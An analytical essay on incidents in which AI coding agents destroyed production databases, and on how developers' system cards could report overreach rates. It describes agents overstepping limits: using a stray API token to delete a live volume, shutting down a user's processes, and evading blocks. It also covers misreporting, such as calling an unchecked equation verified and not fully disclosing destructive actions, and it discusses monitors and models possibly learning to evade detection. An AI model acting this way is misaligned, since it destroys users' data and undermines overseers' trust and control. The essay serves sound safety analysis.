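Users of Claude Opus 4.6 could have foreseen that an agent might pick up a login token nobody had given it, because Anthropic described two such cases in the February system card. Anthropic published no rate, so users could not have worked out how often this happens. But in both database losses described here, much of the damage came from factors that no model's system card covers, such as what a token could do and where the backups were.

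### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its live database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used Opus 4.6 through Cursor. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence of events for Friday, April 24, 2026:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the product for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
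2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume. Railway's system did so without asking for confirmation.
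5. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars whose bookings had vanished. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping rental companies rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but that figure may come from Crane's post, in which he wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

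Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the earlier steps, including the credential mismatch.

Railway responded by giving customers 48 hours to undo any deletion made through its API, as they already could in its dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make token permissions clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Live Science had not yet received a reply from Anthropic when it published *I violated every principle I was given*.

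### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". This reply, which many headlines called a confession, is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the action.

Some of the agent's account can be checked. The agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request, and Crane says the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. The quoted rule did not literally forbid the deletion, because Git has nothing to do with a hosting company's storage. Any programmer would still see that the rule's intent covered it. A deployer's rule that names one tool may not protect anything outside that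 tool.

The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it was mistaken about what it would delete, in addition to overstepping by using the token. But it could have written the same sentence only because the session now showed that live data was gone. The reasoning it wrote before the request would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include it.

Opus 4.6 also took destructive actions without fully disclosing them in several investigations from the audit that Anthropic ran for the Mythos Preview card, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*.

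### What the Opus 4.6 card had described

One of the two token cases in the February card closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. Opus 4.6 needed to search an internal knowledge base at Anthropic but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, the messaging service, on the computer it was using. It used curl, a program for sending web requests, to post a question to a bot in a public channel from its user's account. The PocketOS agent also lacked the access it needed, found a token and used curl. In the card's other case, the model knowingly used another person's GitHub token.

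The card therefore described the behaviour but gave no frequency beyond calling such incidents occasional. The computer-use test with planted credentials didn't supply a rate either. In July, three months after the incident, Anthropic published an upper limit that explicitly covers illegitimate access, but for a different model, Opus 5. That model's card puts attempts to get around restrictions or reach a service illegitimately at under 0.01% of monitored completions.

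The February system card would have reassured someone at PocketOS who checked it for the risk of data deletion. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor about risky infrastructure actions, and one of its examples is "nuking data volumes". This may well have been true in the test, but Anthropic illustrates the caution mostly with cases in which a user gives a harmful instruction and the model warns them or pushes back. At PocketOS, the agent decided on the deletion itself. A model could get better at challenging harmful instructions without becoming more careful about actions it chooses itself.

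The first published figure for destructive behaviour by Opus 4.6, the 8.2% in the Mythos Preview card, appeared 17 days before the incident. It comes from a simulated emergency that resembles the PocketOS session, except that the PocketOS agent could presumably have stopped and asked for help. A reader who found the figure in time would have had good reason to distrust Opus 4.6 near live data, but could not have estimated how often a staging job would end in a deleted database.

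### Applying Anthropic's results to Cursor

Even a precise rate from Anthropic would have described a different product, because its evidence from real coding sessions came from Claude Code and its descriptions of the tests don't mention Cursor. A few outside customers who tried early versions of Opus 4.6 reported "sometimes unwanted levels of thoroughness and resourcefulness", but the system card gives neither a count nor the scaffolds they used.

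A model in Cursor runs with Cursor's system prompt, tools and approval settings, and without Claude Code's safeguards. One of those safeguards, auto mode's classifier, might have blocked the PocketOS request. Crane doesn't state his approval settings, so it's unclear whether someone approved the request or Cursor ran it without asking.

A rate measured in one scaffold could be far off in another. Suppose Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 misused a token in one of every 1,000 Claude Code sessions. With the 25-fold spread that Qu and colleagues found for Sonnet 4.6, the rate could be as low as one in 25,000 in another scaffold, and it could be higher than one in 1,000 in a scaffold with weaker safeguards. Deployers can't apply a standard correction because the size of the spread differs between studies, and Ji and colleagues found almost none.

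Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, is better placed to measure the rate because it controls the prompt and the default settings. Crane writes that Cursor promises, in its documentation, "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also recounts a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. Although this was only one case, it was arguably a more relevant warning for Cursor customers than anything in Anthropic's card, because it showed that written instructions could fail in the product they were using.

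### The course platform that Claude Code destroyed

Two months before the PocketOS incident, Claude Code deleted the servers and database of a course platform run by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published his own account as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

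Grigorev managed his cloud servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them from a written description and records what it manages in a state file. On February 26, 2026, the following happened:

1. He added a new website to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing servers and started creating about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He stopped it partway through.
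3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and not to touch production. Meanwhile he copied over an archive that contained the old state file and pointed the agent to it.
4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list now covered the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

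The command wiped 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the nightly backups, because AWS, the cloud provider, removes them along with the database. AWS had kept a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours later, after he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

Grigorev was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, which explains why Terraform was already creating resources while he was still reading the plan. The skipped checks probably don't explain the deletion, because he saw the proposal and agreed with it, so he would very likely have approved a prompt too. The deletion happened mainly because he and the agent settled on a command and missed that its target had changed.

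Neither account names the model, so the Opus 4.6 card may not even have applied. This table sets the two cases side by side:

| | PocketOS, April 24 | DataTalks.Club, February 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Cursor with Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, model not named |
| Permission mode | Not stated | Permission checks skipped |
| Public beforehand | Two examples of Opus 4.6 using tokens it had found; the 8.2% failure rate; Railway's documentation on deletions | The Replit deletion; examples of Opus 4.6 stopping or overwriting more than it should |
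| What happened | The agent used a token it had found to delete a live volume | The agent ran an agreed deletion on the wrong set of servers |
| Missing | A rate for using found tokens; any overreach rate for Cursor | A destructive-action rate for Claude Code; a rate for mistakes about the target |
| Data back after | About three days | 24 hours |

In one of the February examples for DataTalks.Club, Opus 4.6 concluded that a process it had started was broken and shut down all of the user's processes. That is the same type of mistake, but a reader would have had to generalise a long way from it to predict one involving a Terraform state file.

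### Causes outside a model's card

A system card can describe how readily a model searches for access tokens, deletes things without being asked or mistakes its target. Railway and PocketOS itself were responsible for the other causes of the PocketOS data loss.

The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment of a single project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be right that ordinary tokens can't be limited by operation. If PocketOS had needed a token to manage domains for its live service, one limited to the live environment would presumably still have been able to delete the live volume.

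Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed list of tools. An agent connected this way can still use a more powerful token if it finds one on the disk, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for agents to go rogue is too strong.

Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway restored the data from separate off-site disaster backups, but customers can't plan around backups they don't know about. The recovery also depended on how the data was lost. When another customer later asked for the same help after a command inside the database had erased its contents, Railway's staff replied that this was a very different scenario (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). If the PocketOS agent had emptied the tables rather than deleting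 the volume, Crane might have had only his three-month-old copy.

**Confirmation.** Users could have known that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. On April 13, eleven days before the incident, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume, which held their production data. A Railway employee replied that the API call was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

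These causes determine how much harm a given act does. If the token had reached only the staging environment, the agent would have overreached in exactly the same way, and PocketOS would have lost some test data. For this kind of incident, the risk of lasting loss is roughly:

chance that the agent deletes something with a found token × chance that the token reaches live data × chance that no usable backup survives

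A system card can supply only the first number. PocketOS believed the token was for managing domains, so it would probably have put the second close to zero, when it was actually close to one. If the team had guessed one in 1,000, its estimate of the risk would have been about a thousand times too low, even with an exact rate from Anthropic. That error is much larger than the 25-fold difference between scaffolds.

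### Would better disclosure have changed anything?

Nobody at PocketOS knew that the agent could reach a token capable of deleting the database. Crane writes that they would never have stored the token if they had known what it could do. A published rate would have done little to correct this misunderstanding. A team that thinks its tokens can only change web domains might reasonably carry on even if it were told that Opus 4.6 uses a stray token in one of every 1,000 sessions.

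But a warning can help even a deployer who doesn't know that a dangerous token exists. A warning that the agent searches unrelated files for tokens gives the deployer a reason to look for them. A team could search its project folders in an afternoon and move every token somewhere the agent can't read, without working out what each one permits. This would very probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

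Anthropic had already published two such examples, but the people who needed them were unlikely to find them on page 94 of a card of more than 200 pages. The introduction mentions that the model sometimes takes risky actions without asking permission, but this wouldn't prompt many people to search for old tokens. Crane's post suggests he relied on having the best available model and explicit safety rules. If he had read that far, the card's examples and its results on prompts that discourage such actions would have given him reason to doubt both. Cursor could have shown the same warning when a customer selected Opus 4.6.

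A rate might have been more useful to Railway than to PocketOS. Suppose agents delete a live volume by mistake in one of every million sessions. A team that runs 1,000 sessions a year can ignore that risk. A hosting company whose customers run a million sessions a month should expect one such loss a month, and so has a strong reason to offer an undo period. Railway added one within days of the incident, so this was evidently feasible.

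The objection is stronger in the DataTalks.Club case. Grigorev teaches Terraform and had rejected the agent's advice to keep the projects separate. He had also seen one warning sign that evening, when the agent started creating a hundred resources. A percentage in a system card probably would not have stopped him. He blames his own overconfidence rather than Claude.

After the loss, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups outside Terraform and a daily test that they can be restored. These remedies don't depend on knowing how often agents overreach. He told Rootly that an agent shouldn't have access to a production database in the first place. But he still keeps development and production in the same AWS account, since separating them seemed like too much work for one person. An agent with full access to that account could still reach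 the live database.

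## What reporting format would have helped deployers?

A one-page table in each system card would have helped deployers more than a longer warning. PocketOS lacked a rate for one kind of overreach in one product, and Shumer lacked a rate for one permission mode. A table has a cell for each such combination, so readers can notice figures the developer left out much more easily than in prose.

The table below uses a format proposed for this reference, not one that OpenAI uses. Its entries for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the public record. Undated entries are from the July system card, those marked "July 16" are from OpenAI's explanation of the file deletions, and those marked "Sept." are from the GPT-6 Astra card. A blank cell means OpenAI hasn't published enough to fill it.

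| Kind of overreach, most severe first | Permission mode and safeguards | Scaffold and prompt | Task type | Events over sessions | 95% interval | Change from GPT-5.5 | Example | Recommended setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data or systems destroyed, coding | Mostly full access, no sandbox or review (July 16) | Codex (July 16) | | | | | Cleaned up three wrong virtual machines | Safer permission modes (July 16) |
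| Data or systems destroyed, office software | Confirmation policy on (Sept.) | | Confusing office tasks (Sept.) | 0.0%, or 2.9% with policy off; no counts (Sept.) | | | | Policy on, the default (Sept.) |
| Credentials used without permission | | | | | | | Copied login tokens to another machine | |
| Data sent where it should not go | Confirmation policy on (Sept.) | | Confusing office tasks (Sept.) | 8.8%, or 14.1% with policy off; no counts (Sept.) | | | | Policy on, the default (Sept.) |
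| Block or refusal evaded | Auto-review only (Sept.) | | Office work after a refusal (Sept.) | 5%; no counts (Sept.) | | | | |
| User's edits overwritten | | No extra cautious prompt | Coding with planted edits | 17%; no counts | | Up from 12% | | |
| Unrequested extra work | | | | | | | | |
| All serious misbehaviour | | Codex, usual prompt (Sept.) | OpenAI staff's coding | 73 of 54,218 turns (Sept.) | 0.11% to 0.17% (calculated, Sept.) | Up; amount only in a chart | Reported an unchecked equation as verified | Supervise long jobs |

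Of the 64 cells, 37 are blank, and 54 would have been blank on July 9. Fourteen of the later entries rely on the card for a different model, where few people running Sol would have looked. The only row with a proper count combines every kind of serious misbehaviour. The row for destruction during coding, which matters most to someone with a live database, has no rate.

Clear row labels would also have settled a disagreement about the July chart. Transformer read its longest bar, 0.00251 (0.251%, or about one turn in 400), as the rate of all serious misbehaviour in coding, while thezvi read it as the rate of circumventing restrictions alone. If thezvi is right, the total July rate was higher than 0.251%, and the September estimate of 0.135% was lower than July's by more than a factor of about 1.9.

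The table should have separate rows for any permission mode that accounts for more than, say, 5% of sessions. This rule would have required Anthropic to report on bypassed permission checks. Developers should write "not measured" in a cell rather than drop the row. They should also state the rule they used to choose each example and label the table with a date and the exact model version.

### Testing the format on the incidents

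This back-test checks whether the table would have warned the people who lost data. For each incident, we identify the most relevant cell and assess whether anyone could have filled it in before the model's release.

| Incident | Cell that would have mattered | Could a test have filled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer's home directory | Data destroyed in coding, full access without a sandbox | Yes |
| Kudish's home directory | Data destroyed in coding, with sub-agents | Yes |
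| Lemos's live database | Data destroyed in coding, full access with a live database in reach | Mostly |
| PocketOS | Use of credentials found outside the task, in Cursor | Yes, but more easily by Cursor's maker |
| DataTalks.Club | Data destroyed in coding, permission checks skipped, server-management tools | Doubtful |

To test for Shumer's case, OpenAI could have given Sol cleanup jobs on disposable virtual machines with full access on, then compared every file on the machine before and after. The comparison would have caught any missing file, even one the agent deleted unintentionally, so the testers would not have needed to anticipate the `$HOME` mistake. Zhong and colleagues had run agents on file tasks with hidden side effects by April, about three months before Sol's general release, so the method was available.

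OpenAI also had a reason to look, because months before the release, users had reported mass deletions under full access, some after a cleanup request, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. Their posts supply the task type and mode for the first row of the table.

The main difficulty is the size of the test. If Sol deleted a home directory in one cleanup job out of 1,000, 3,000 runs would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one deletion. If the true rate was one in 100,000, the testers would almost certainly have seen none and entered "0 of 3,000, below 0.1%" in the table. That entry would be accurate, but it might have reassured Shumer more than the forum posts.

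To reproduce Lemos's case, testers need a project whose tests empty a database, with a dummy "live" database within reach. That is easy enough to build, but testers can't learn from it how many customers leave a real live database exposed in the same way.

For the PocketOS case, Anthropic could have planted credentials in a Claude Code coding test, as it had already done in its February computer-use test. Only Anysphere could easily have produced the figure for Cursor with its real prompt and default settings. The DataTalks.Club loss is the hardest to anticipate, because a tester would have had to think of both an outdated Terraform state file and a user who approves the wrong deletion. The last column would have been more useful there than any rate, since a recommendation to keep agents away from commands that delete whole server setups would have covered the case.

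The back-test also shows that the proposed table needs to cover sub-agents, which were involved in two of the three Sol incidents but have no column. The entry for scaffold and prompt should therefore state whether the agent could delegate to sub-agents, as Sol does in Ultra mode.

These results make the format look more useful than it is, because its columns were chosen after the incidents were known. Some later failure will depend on a condition that nobody thought to list.

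### What only early use can reveal

Before release, a developer can measure how an agent behaves when it meets a trap, such as a missing target, a stray token, a blocked command or an ambiguous folder. The developer can also vary the permission mode, reasoning effort and system prompt to see how much each affects that behavior. OpenAI's July remark about persistent prompts suggests that the company had already made some such comparison.

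It can't measure how often customers' work contains such traps. That depends on how many people turn on full access, what they leave on their machines, and whether their hosting company deletes backups along with the data. OpenAI's simulation can't measure this either, because it replays only sessions from OpenAI's own staff.

After release, though, OpenAI now collects much of the missing information. With GPT-6 Astra, it began monitoring all outside use in which the model calls tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It therefore has both the number of flagged actions and the amount of use they came from. It also reports that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions from the agent's actions alone, without its written reasoning. Destructive actions are thus probably among the easiest kinds of overreach to count in real use.

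A system card that isn't updated after release can't include any of this. Developers already amend their cards when they want to. OpenAI added prompt-injection tests to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, and on September 22 it corrected the health scores in the Astra card after finding a misconfigured test. The same procedure would have worked for adding a line about full access and deleted home directories.

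It seems worthwhile to revise the card on a schedule, perhaps 30 days after release, to replace simulated rates with observed ones, and to add a note immediately whenever the developer confirms a pattern of serious harm. In July, OpenAI identified the risky setting a week after release, and The Decoder reported that the company was updating its developer documentation to steer users towards safer modes. A dated entry in the first row of the card would have put the same advice next to the relevant warning.

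Bug reports could provide data for these updates. The form lasertiger used to complain about GPT-6 Sol asks for the Codex version, model and platform. If it also required users to give their permission mode, OpenAI could sort such reports by the setting that mattered most in July.

### The frequency bands in medicine leaflets

European medicine leaflets solve a similar problem. Manufacturers must warn patients about side effects that vary widely in severity and frequency, many of them too rare to measure well in trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) prescribes a fixed set of frequency bands, each with a word and a numerical range. *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, traces these bands to an international working group on drug safety information.

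This table applies the bands to rates for AI agents. The last column is an illustration, since no regulator classifies agents this way.

| Band | Frequency | Agent behaviour that would fall in it |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | Mild misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol (19.46% of replayed turns) |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Working around a block, near-final Mythos 5 (9 of 886 uses) |
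| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Serious misbehaviour by Sol (0.135% of replayed turns) |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra (0.063% of replayed turns) |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Evading a restriction, Mythos Preview (under 0.01% of completions) |
| Not known | Data can't support an estimate | Data destroyed by Sol in ordinary coding |

On this scale, Sol's serious misbehaviour is "uncommon" by both the July and September estimates. In July, OpenAI used the word "low", which has no such fixed meaning.

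In its model text for cancer medicines, EMA asks manufacturers to state how many trials and patients the frequency bands are based on, and the median length of exposure. The text also has a place for side effects that emerged after the medicine went on sale. EMA lets manufacturers count every adverse event, whatever its cause, as long as they say so. An agent developer could likewise count every lost file without first deciding whether the agent exceeded its authority or made a mistake.

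The European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics (SmPC)* (2009) even covers side effects that no trial has found. It tells manufacturers to divide 3 by the number of people studied and use the result as the upper limit on the side effect's frequency. If a reaction turned up in practice but in none of 3,600 trial subjects, the limit is 1 in 1,200, and the manufacturer lists the reaction as "rare". By the same rule, the zero in OpenAI's 151-task test of dots would support no label rarer than "common".

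The comparison fails because medicine counts patients, each over a whole course of treatment, while OpenAI counts single turns. At Sol's September rate, a deployer who runs 1,000 turns has about a 74% chance of at least one serious flag, so serious misbehaviour would be "very common" if counted per deployer. Any developer who uses medicine's frequency labels also has to specify a standard unit, or the smallest unit will always produce the most reassuring label. A session is probably the best compromise, because deployers can count their own sessions.

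### Crash rates for driverless cars

The other half of the idea, a continuous count from real use, comes from driverless cars. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies since 2021 to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The order produces a list of crashes but no rate, and NHTSA cautions that its counts are not adjusted for distance driven.

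The mileage comes from the companies. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel, and separates crashes by severity, such as those with any reported injury and those in which an airbag went off. It compares its crash rates per million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. By that comparison, its cars have far fewer injury crashes.

Waymo wrote that analysis itself, but outsiders can check the crashes against the reports that NHTSA collects. Agent developers publish neither incident counts nor the session counts they hold, and no public body in the United States collects reports of ordinary data loss caused by agents. If one did, and developers published their monthly session counts for each permission mode, anyone could work out a rough rate. That rate would still be too low, because a deleted folder is easier to leave unreported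 than a crash.

The human comparison would also be valuable for agents. Programmers delete the wrong folder too, and if deployers knew how often this happened in similar work, they could judge whether an agent increases or reduces the risk. A comparison with the previous model is easier to produce, but deployers can't learn this from it.

### What the law requires

Current rules do little to make developers publish such a table. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

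SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Losing a car rental company's bookings falls far below that threshold. The law does not require developers to publish an overreach rate, a sample size or a permission mode. It does require them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but that duty is also limited to extreme events, so neither the PocketOS deletion nor the lost home directories would have triggered it.

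New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Deployers would learn of disasters sooner, but developers wouldn't have to publish failure rates for everyday work.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can establish whether a developer keeps its own promises. If a developer promised in its safety framework to measure overreach by permission mode, an auditor could check whether it did.

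The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires the most detail about tests. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories that develop the most advanced models report their evaluation results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples would remove much of the doubt about how OpenAI and Anthropic choose their examples. But the public gets only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so a test of ordinary file deletions could easily fall outside the report.

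A developer could therefore comply with all four regimes and leave most of the proposed table blank, though nothing in SB 53 prevents it from publishing a fuller system card.

### Objections to standard rates

**Rates go out of date.** OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, and the cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 followed at intervals of eight to eleven weeks. One name can also cover more than one model. In August, OpenAI had to distinguish two versions of Sol by month. Every figure should therefore be dated, but these changes are only a weak argument against publishing rates. OpenAI published results from two runs of its coding simulation in September alone, so producing new rates is evidently feasible. An old rate also remains useful as a baseline for the next model.

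**Rates differ by scaffold.** A complete table is impractical because four scaffolds and four permission modes make 16 combinations per model. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs per combination, or 480,000 in total. But deployers don't need all 16 from one company. The model's developer can test its own scaffold in the default mode and in the least protected mode that many customers use, and Anysphere and GitHub can do the same for Cursor and Copilot. Even rates for two modes of one scaffold would let a deployer see how much the sandbox changed the rate, which nobody could work out for Sol in July.

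**Developers will train to the test.** This worry is more serious, because if a standard test helps sell models, developers will work to raise their scores, and some of that work won't improve the agent. Developers can limit the damage by writing tests after training, as OpenAI's card says it did for two of its September tests of obeying restrictions. thezvi suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic run their tests on each other's models, which would also give readers something to compare a score with.

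Counts from real use are harder to game, but they can still fall without the problems becoming rarer. OpenAI's monitor relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's. METR (2026) warns that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer problems, since they may have learned to evade detection. For data loss, counting what happened to the files would partly solve this, because a deleted folder is gone whatever the agent wrote about it.

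**Candid developers will look worse.** A company that monitors more sessions, or more kinds of misbehaviour, will find more of it. OpenAI took that risk when it widened its monitor's categories between July and September. Its July disclosures also led to a headline about cheating. Still, Transformer credited OpenAI with describing the behaviour, and METR counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring and sharing of internal incidents in its favour.

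This objection is strong while publication is voluntary, because praise from evaluators probably doesn't make up for lost customers. It would be much weaker if every developer had to fill in the same table. A rival's blank cells would then be as visible as OpenAI's numbers, and a large customer could ask about them before signing a contract. The table should also include the share of known cases the monitor catches, so that a developer gains nothing by using a poor monitor.

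A rate of 0.135% looks exact, but OpenAI's two estimates for Sol differ by a factor of nearly two. Frequency bands such as "rare" and "uncommon" help because both estimates fall in the same band. But bands can also hide changes, since a rate could rise from 0.11% to 0.9% and stay "uncommon", while a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would move a model from "rare" to "uncommon". The card should therefore give the band for quick reading and also the raw count, which OpenAI reported as 73 flags in 54,218 tasks. OpenAI already prints 95% intervals next to the jailbreak scores in the same card, so adding them to the overreach figures would take very little work.
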